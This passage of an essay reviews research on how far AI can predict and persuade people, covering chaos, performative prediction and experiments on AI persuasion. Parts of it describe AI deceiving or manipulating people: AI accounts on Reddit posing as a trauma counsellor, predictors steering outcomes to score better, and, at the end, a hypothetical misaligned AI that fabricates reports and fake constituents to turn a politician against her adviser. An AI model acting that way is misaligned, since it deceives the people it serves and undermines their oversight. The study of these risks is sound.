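where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The prediction becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the horizon of prediction:

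$$\delta e^{\lambda t} = \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Measuring ten times as precisely reduces the initial error from δ to δ/10. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of that error, this adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, however precise the measurement already was. If errors double every day, λ is ln 2 per day, and a forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable size can predict about ten days ahead. Measuring ten times as precisely adds about 3.3 days, and measuring a million times as precisely adds only about 20.

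Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, use this kind of limit to argue that intelligence has a ceiling in some domains. Their standard example is the weather. Simulations beat the historical averages for the place and season for about ten days, and after that they do worse. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically, though they can be orderly too, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into different actions. Heninger and Johnson think it probably does for some important kinds of behaviour. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder.

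The step from neurons to decisions is the weakest part of this argument because chaos in the details can leave the large-scale result unchanged, as with the boiling kettle. The official's neurons may fire differently every time she looks at a photograph of a cracked bearing, but she may still close the bridge every time. Chaos matters most when she is torn between two options and a passing thought could settle the choice.

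Some readers of the essay replied that chaos also makes a system easier to steer. If tiny differences have large effects, someone who knows a system's state and how it works can move it a long way with tiny pushes. The formula shows why repeated pushes help so much. In the system whose errors double every day, a controller could measure the state every morning with an error of one thousandth and correct any deviation it finds. The remaining deviation would grow to only about two thousandths by the next morning, when the controller would correct it again. The horizon for a single prediction is still ten days, but the controller can keep the system on course for years. Heninger and Johnson mention pinball as a chaotic game, and one commenter pointed out that an expert player copes by keeping the ball where the flippers can reach it.

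This reply holds only if the controller knows the system well and stays in contact with it. One reader thought that a retreat in nature would be enough to clear a person's mind if an AI could influence them only through continual small interventions. People also correct deviations themselves, and faster than the controller does. A friend who has lunch with the official every day may undo whatever a weekly report achieved. Someone could also base some decisions on a source of randomness that the AI can't predict or influence.

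### When people know that an AI has predicted them

In the cases so far, the person did not know about the prediction. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested what people do when they believe an AI has already predicted their choice but don't know what it predicted. The researchers ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

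Each participant saw two boxes. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. The participant could take both boxes or only Box B. The instructions explained that an AI had already predicted this choice and that nobody could now change the contents. If the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, it contained $3, and if the AI had predicted both boxes, it was empty. That gives four possible payments:

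| | Participant takes only Box B | Participant takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| AI predicted only Box B | $3 | $4 |
| AI predicted both boxes | $0 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. This argument for "two-boxing" relies on *causal* reasoning, which means judging a choice by what it can still bring about. The argument for "one-boxing" relies on *evidential* reasoning, which means treating the choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B usually get $3, and people who take both usually get only $1.

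The AI didn't actually predict anything. In Study 1, the program always put $3 in Box B for the AI group, who saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. A comparison group saw a picker wheel and learned that chance had decided the contents. In the AI group, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel group.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 601 people and varied how much contact they had with the system. Some of them first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. It asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, described their personality, and finished by implying that it knew what they would do. The conversation made no detectable difference. Afterward, 42.0% took only Box B, compared with 45.0% of people whose instructions only mentioned an AI. With a random generator, 15.3% took only Box B, whether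 or not they had tried the generator beforehand.

Across both studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people one-boxed. The odds roughly doubled in Study 1, from 26/74 to 41/59, and more than quadrupled in Study 2. The effect reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI would have predicted. A one-boxer gives up $1, which is a quarter of the $4 available if Box B is full and all of the money available if it is empty.

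Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy don't seem to explain why some took only one box. Before learning the result, participants in Study 2 estimated that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them anything about its accuracy. That is too low to justify one-boxing for the average participant, even by evidential reasoning. If the AI is right with probability *q*, one-boxers can expect 3*q* dollars and two-boxers 1 + 3(1 − *q*), so one-boxing pays better only when *q* is above two thirds. One-boxers also gave about the same estimates as two-boxers. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers differ in treating their upcoming choice as tied to the prediction. Beliefs about free will didn't predict who took only one box. One-boxers tended to be more willing to take risks and to know more about AI, so the effect is hard to blame on ignorance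 of AI.

Neither kind of reasoning recommends leaving a dollar behind because of a picker wheel, yet 15 to 26% of people did. Some of the one-boxing in every group was probably confusion or indifference, even though participants had to pass a comprehension check. The stakes were also small. The important result is the difference between the groups, which was large in both studies.

In Study 3, 303 people read three everyday versions of the puzzle. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction about whether they would interview elsewhere. They must then decide whether to accept an interview with another company, knowing that turning it down can't affect the offer. People chose the equivalent of one-boxing in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction. The scenarios were hypothetical,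 but the results suggest that people respond to a supposed authority on their behaviour whether or not it is a machine.

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the rest. The share of one-boxers stayed about the same in the first group and fell in the second, though 30.6% of the second group still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share with the random generator in Study 2. Anyone in the second group who took only Box B got nothing and could see that the AI had been wrong about them. The AI never learned anything or changed a prediction, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because participants changed their choices.

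### Predictions that come true because somebody made them

A prediction that changes the thing it predicts is now called a *performative prediction*. A forecast of light traffic on a road can fill the road with cars, while a video may become popular because a recommendation system predicted that people would like it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

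In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for this. Suppose that the river town holds a referendum on a new bridge and a pollster publishes a forecast *x* of the share who will vote yes. Some voters like to join the winning side, so the actual share is

$$R(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x.$$

If the pollster announces 40%, 50% vote yes, and if the pollster announces 80%, 70% do. If the pollster announces 60%, exactly 60% vote yes. A forecast that comes true after it is published is a *fixed point*, a value for which *R*(*x*) = *x*, where *R*(*x*) is the result when the published forecast is *x*. Simon's argument shows that at least one fixed point exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0%, or above 100% when the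 forecast is 100%, so a continuous curve has to meet the line on which forecast and result are equal.

The proof allows for more than one such forecast. Suppose voters in the town follow the crowd more strongly, so that 20% vote yes if the forecast is 40% or less, 80% vote yes if it is 60% or more, and the share rises steadily in between. A published forecast of 20%, 50% or 80% would then come true. Accuracy can't determine which of these to publish, so the pollster's choice also decides the result of the referendum, which could be a heavy defeat or a comfortable victory.

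The pollster needn't know that this is happening. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies what happens when a company repeatedly retrains a model on data that the model has already influenced. In the first version of the referendum, a pollster who starts at 40% and always publishes the previous result as the next forecast will announce 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on towards 60%, halving the error each time. In the second version, a pollster who starts at 51% moves to 53%, 59%, 77% and then 80%, while one who starts at 49% ends up at 20%.

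Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model. The loss is the error score that training tries to reduce. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how sensitive its slope is to changes in the data. The condition requires that people not respond too strongly to the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a result that doesn't need this condition. If at least a small part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the real quality of a product, a suitably restrained form of retraining converges towards the direction of that part, even if the model's own influence is far larger. This is some reassurance that a very influential predictor need not drift wherever its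 early guesses send it, as long as something about people stays stable whatever the model predicts.

Even a stable forecast may not get the best score. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *f* that the official will close the old bridge, and this affects her slightly, so that she closes it with probability 0.6 + 0.2*f*. The accurate forecast is 75%, because she then closes the bridge with a probability of exactly 75%. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875. But a forecaster who announces 83% raises that probability to about 77% and gets a better expected score, 0.183. As with the four messages to the council member, the forecaster scores better by making the person easier to predict, here even though the forecast is less accurate. This is one case of a biased-coin example that Perdomo and colleagues use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the general point as a difference between *learning*,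 which improves a prediction by finding out how people behave, and *steering*, which improves it by changing how they behave, a difference that the Brier score alone doesn't measure.

The consequences can be worse than a few percentage points. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and most survive, but if it predicts 20%, they don't get it and most die. No prediction can be accurate, because the risk jumps at the threshold and Simon's argument no longer applies. The prediction with the best expected score is 70%, which is just low enough to deny these patients extra care.

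Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors what would happen under each treatment and to reward each only for being more accurate than the others. A predictor that makes the outcome easier to predict helps its rivals just as much, so it gains nothing by steering the outcome. Hudson proved that the decision-maker can then identify the best action. The basic proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and experiments so far have used only a toy environment. The remedy also works only for AI systems that are actually rewarded for accuracy, so it wouldn't have stopped the adviser in the river town from wanting the bridge closed.

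### Defying a prediction

A stubborn official can deliberately create a jump like the hospital's. She decides to leave the bridge open if anyone shows her a prediction that she will close it, and to close it if anyone shows her the opposite prediction. Neither prediction can come true once she has seen it. Nesov, in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, treats this ability to defy a prediction as the test of whether a decision is really one's own. A superintelligence might show a person a formal proof of what she is about to do, but she can still do something else. Her decision then makes the proof wrong. If the proof was valid, she would never have been in a position to read it and defy it. Nesov thinks that a proof explains her behaviour only if she is the sort of person who defers to such proofs, and objects that "that's no way to live".

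A commenter replied that an AI required to show its proof would search for a proof P that a person who reads P will do what P predicts. A pollster faces the same problem with an electorate. The search can succeed only if there is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that remains true after the person reads it. If an official defies every prediction about the bridge, there is no fixed point for even the most intelligent AI to find. A probabilistic forecast might still be correct. If her chance of closing the bridge falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast probability rises from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% will be correct but useless.

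But few people would go that far. An official who defies predictions on principle has to leave a dangerous bridge open whenever somebody predicts that she will close it. If the AI attaches photographs of the cracked bearings to its prediction, she may well decide that proving it wrong isn't worth risking a collapse. The AI can also arrange her other inputs, so it has many more options to search through than the two bare statements. Nesov answers that enough of this manipulation would leave no person there to make the decision. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a person's own choice.

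Anyone who knows that the stubborn official always does the opposite of what is predicted can easily control her, a weakness the proof leaves out. An AI that wants the bridge closed only has to tell her that she will leave it open. That prediction is false, and the AI correctly expects her to close the bridge after reading it. Her defiance therefore protects her only against an AI that has to show her what it really expects.

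It isn't clear how many people would defy a prediction in practice. In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, participants learned the AI's prediction only after each choice, so they could defy the next prediction only by guessing that it would be the same. In the group for which the AI always predicted one-boxing, that guess would have been right every time, and defying the prediction would have earned them an extra dollar. Over five rounds, the share of people who took only Box B hardly changed.

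## How persuasive AI is in controlled experiments

To get the bridge closed, the adviser in the river town had to predict how the official would respond to a report and also produce one that would change her mind. Researchers have directly tested whether AI can change people's minds. In written conversation, it now persuades people better than professionals do, mostly by giving them a lot of information quickly. Giving it personal information about them has helped surprisingly little so far.

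### How the experiments work

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade residents of the river town that the old bridge should close. They ask 2,000 residents to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and a computer then assigns each resident at random to one of two conversations. Half of them talk to a chatbot that argues for closure. The other half, the control group, talk to one about something unrelated, such as recycling. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the average rises from 48 to 58 in the first group and from 48 to 50 in the control group, the effect of the persuasive conversation is

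$$(58 - 48) - (50 - 48) = 8 \text{ points}.$$

The control group shows how much people would have changed their answers anyway, for instance because they had second thoughts. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. To compare AI with people, researchers add a group that talks to human persuaders, preferably without telling anyone whether their partner is an AI or a person.

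An average shift of 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 can come from everyone moving by 8 points or from one person in ten moving by 80. The share of people who change sides also depends on where they started. If participants' first answers were spread evenly across the scale, raising each by 8 would move about 8% of them past the midpoint, but it would move nobody past it if all the answers were close to 0 or 100. The figure is easier to interpret when the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, because a difference of 8 percentage points means that eight more people in every hundred did it.

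### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick the most favorable analysis later. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British political questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the pension age. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

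The 295 human persuaders ranged from ordinary people recruited online to debaters who had competed at world championships. The researchers also held a four-round tournament to find talented amateurs and hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour.

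The AI systems were more persuasive than all of these groups. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved them 5.9 points further, so its effect was nearly twice theirs. The debaters still lost to the AI after the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them train against it, review their past results and see what it would have said at important moments.

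In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for this charity between 2016 and 2023. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, a conversation with a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 17.2 pence, a lead of 10.8 pence for the AI. The revised version of November 2026 puts the lead at 14.7 pence and describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The lead is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could have been anything from zero to 12.8 pence by the June figures. The canvassers also had to type, and some of their skill probably depends on voice and manner.

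An earlier review seems to contradict these results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different scales, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread:

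$$g \approx \frac{\text{average for AI} - \text{average for humans}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

The measure, Hedges' *g*, also includes a small correction for sample size. The combined result was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a *g* of 0.02 would be a half-point advantage for AI, and the canvassers' 5.9-point deficit would be a *g* of about 0.24.

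The review mostly covers older AI models used in a less persuasive format. Its search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message and had no conversation. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average obscures large differences between comparisons. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, format and topic together, conversations were much more persuasive than single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations. But this analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and they warn that it may fit noise in the data. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

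*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, had already found an advantage for AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to persuade people taking an online quiz to choose particular answers. Claude was more persuasive whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong, so it raised people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

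### Why the AI won

The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether this mattered by restricting the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds before each. The AI then made only about 12 such claims per conversation, and the coached debaters tied with it.

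People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points in each case. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but these ratings fell only about half as much, and they found the AI more human. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was about one point and may have been zero.

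The larger 2025 experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gave a similar result. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

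These experiments don't prove that the facts themselves persuade people, because none of them varied the number of facts while holding everything else constant. An AI that writes faster and sends longer messages can also answer more objections and seem more knowledgeable. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI writes with more conviction than people do. But the AI's tie with the coached debaters suggests that it was no better than people at choosing words when both wrote at the same pace.

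If an AI's main advantage is the number of claims it makes, that advantage may be hard to extend much further. The researchers related persuasiveness to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling of the number adds the same amount. After going from 12 claims to 37, an AI would have to make about 114 to gain as much again, and few people could take in that many in a quarter of an hour. However, a future AI may find other ways to persuade.

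### Whether it helps to know the person

Telling a model to use facts increased its persuasiveness more than personalising its arguments did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine personal details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), while telling a model to use facts added 2.29 points. Even when a second model used the personal information to choose among several possible replies, the gain was less than one point.

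The best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 participants had short debates on topics such as politics with either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. That is an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement after the debate (64.4 / 35.6 ≈ 1.81). Because the comparison is with human opponents, the figure combines the benefit of personal information with any advantage GPT-4 had without it, so it is weaker evidence for personalization than it looks.

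Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages customised for the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversation 41 to 52% more persuasive than a static message, so the study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues may have missed some real differences.

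Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. In both, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies. An adviser who misjudges the official may therefore do worse than one who gives her a standard summary.

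Personalisation may influence decisions more easily than political opinions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI changed people's decisions when it adapted its advice to their context, while adapting its style had no detectable effect on how they saw the AI. Participants' average rating of the AI's influence on them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 when the advice was adapted, so they were at least partly aware of that influence. An AI may also influence people strongly without having any information about them. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people had to decide about a fictional situation about which they had no previous knowledge or opinions. They were more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant's messages weren't personalised.

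These results show that AI can persuade people without knowing much about them, but not that detailed knowledge would be useless. Knowing someone's age, party and one stated opinion reveals little about how they differ from similar people, and even the digital twins with over 500 answers from each person predicted individuals poorly. An assistant with years of someone's private conversations would have far more information, and experiments this short can't test whether that would make it more persuasive.

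### From opinions to votes and signatures

Shortly before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change how people intended to vote. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two main candidates (Science in Poland, *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*). More than 2,300 people took part in the United States, where the conversations lasted about six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

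In Canada and Poland, the AI moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. About one person in ten in those countries reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Many Americans had probably already made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Nature Asia notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They also may not have voted the way they said they would.

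The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has also measured AI's effect on people's actions. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of mother pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign with their name and email address on a separate website. The AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and a different set of strategies.

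Facts seemed to matter much less for getting signatures than for changing opinions. In the second experiment, information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7. Across the conditions, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). These figures are imprecise. With only eight strategies to compare, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

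Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mostly from people who already did. An AI that gets supporters to sign has changed what they do without changing what they want. This may be enough for somebody who cares only about the outcome. The adviser didn't have to make the official care about safety, because she already did.

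### How long the effects last

Much of the change in people's opinions disappears within weeks. Researchers in several of these projects questioned participants again after the experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did the same in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, after paying people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably.

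| Source | Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British politics, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| News Central TV | US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | British politics | 5 to 10 months | 15% |

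In the longest follow-up, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. That is more than the one-month figures would suggest. If the effect shrank by about 60% every month, only about 1% of it would remain after five months. The decline probably slows after the first few weeks, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments with different models.

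An AI that talks to someone regularly could repeat its arguments before their effect fades. It is unclear whether this would work, because Schoenegger and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions with the same people, while human persuaders did not.

### How accurate the claims were

An AI that persuades people by giving them many facts could be a good teacher if those facts are accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims and compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared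 with 78% under the other instructions.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims don't seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both this study and the voter study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model told to produce many facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones. The errors may also be more common on one side than the other. Nature Asia reports that Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting on the voter study, warned that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies"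 even when explicitly told to be truthful.

Even if every claim were accurate, an adviser could still influence people by leaving information out, because checking claims one at a time doesn't reveal what is missing.

### What the experiments leave out

Most participants were paid to have a conversation that they might never have started on their own. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot quietly argue for a position during eight weeks of ordinary use, it moved opinions only about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. The actions in the other experiments, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition, were much easier than changing jobs or closing a bridge. And because the conversations were in writing, they show little about how people would respond to a voice or a face.

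In most of the experiments, each person heard from only one persuader. Outside the laboratory, people could ask a colleague about the AI's claims before deciding, or ask another AI to argue the opposite case. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether training could help people resist persuasion.

The results are also averages. An AI can shift the opinions of a thousand people by an average of 13 points without predicting which of them will change their minds. That may be enough to win a vote, as with the council of 101 independent members, but it wouldn't let the adviser predict how one official will decide.

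## Whether persuading individuals amounts to steering a society

The AI persuaders in these experiments moved opinions far enough to swing most elections, provided that every voter would talk to them. Few voters seem willing to. Researchers at Yale placed Facebook advertisements that offered people a dollar to discuss politics with an AI. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese digest of a feature in *Science*, the advertisements went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them had a conversation of at least two rounds. Even if the AI moved each of the 73 by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average opinion of the 8,000 would move by only

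$$\frac{73}{8000} \times 10 \approx 0.09 \text{ points}.$$

### Little sign of it outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One of them got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10 to 20% of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

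The election result is weak evidence, because many things affect how people vote in a midterm and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An advertisement also can't answer objections, as a chatbot can. The reply rate is more informative because it directly measures how hard it is to get people's attention, which Simon (2026) argues is harder than persuading them, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. With a million dollars, a campaign could therefore persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That would help a campaign, but it wouldn't give anyone control of a country.

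Even a chatbot that people already use may get few chances to persuade them about a particular issue. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings. In an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would have gained the chatbot's side about one percentage point, which could be chance, compared with 21 points from one openly persuasive conversation.

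Too few openings can't be the whole explanation. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many of these arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more likely to change their minds. A passing mention is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

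In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) tries to combine the two kinds of evidence. Linch sorts persuaders into four rough tiers: the median person, the median professional (such as a salesperson or diplomat), the best humans at each kind of persuasion, and anything clearly better than them. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, founding movements and changing what people think others believe, as well as winning arguments. On this definition, Linch puts current AI between the median person and the median professional, because its effects on the world seem smaller than the laboratory results would suggest.

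One field experiment provides contrary evidence. Researchers in Zurich secretly let AI accounts argue on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of users. The AI lied freely about who it was, posing, for instance, as a trauma counsellor. Linch finds this more realistic than most experiments because an AI with dangerous aims would lie too. But people come to that forum to invite others to change their minds, so the AI already had their attention.

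All of this evidence concerns attempts to change many people's opinions with messages or short conversations. An AI could gain power over a society in other ways, some of which require hardly any persuasion of this kind.

### Long relationships with many users

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) argues that the main limit on persuasion is the time a persuader can spend with each person. A canvasser gets a few minutes, while a spouse gets years and probably has far more influence. Barnes imagines two AI products that would also have years with each user. A *companion bot* forms an emotional bond with its user over some months and then affects her opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, but somebody else can choose which opinions it promotes. An *assistant bot* earns its user's trust by being right about everyday matters she can check. She then relies on it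 for questions she can't check and lets it summarise the news.

Either product could renew its influence before it fades if she keeps coming back, and she probably would. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-term studies by the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. They became most attached to systems that sought a relationship only moderately, so a company might do best with a companion that doesn't seem needy. But these findings concern attachment, and somebody can be attached to a companion without adopting its political views.

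Barnes also gives an evolutionary reason for doubting that people are easy to manipulate. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that work for a stranger. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could convert people in ten minutes, but it is less convincing for an AI companion someone has talked to for three years, because that AI is no longer a stranger.

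People may also be less guarded with an AI than with a human stranger. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently think an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it. They might resist more on questions that matter more to them than when to exercise.

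The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence so far that familiarity with a chatbot doesn't make much difference to how persuasive it is, though the relationships it tested were short. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before it started to argue with them. The effect was larger among people who trusted it, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but chance could easily explain the difference.

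A company may also change its users' opinions without trying to. Barnes expects an assistant trained on customer approval to learn to tell people what they want to hear. Users would become surer of whatever they already believed. That could do a society a lot of harm without moving it towards an outcome anyone had chosen.

### Advice to the people who decide

An AI could steer a society by advising a few powerful people rather than millions of users. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI wants her to stop trusting a longtime adviser. The AI has earned her confidence. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that the adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that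 the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think-tank report that portrays his foreign policy advice as consistently bad. Constituents, some of whom don't exist, write to demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the evidence in his favour, the AI shows her the weakest arguments it can find.

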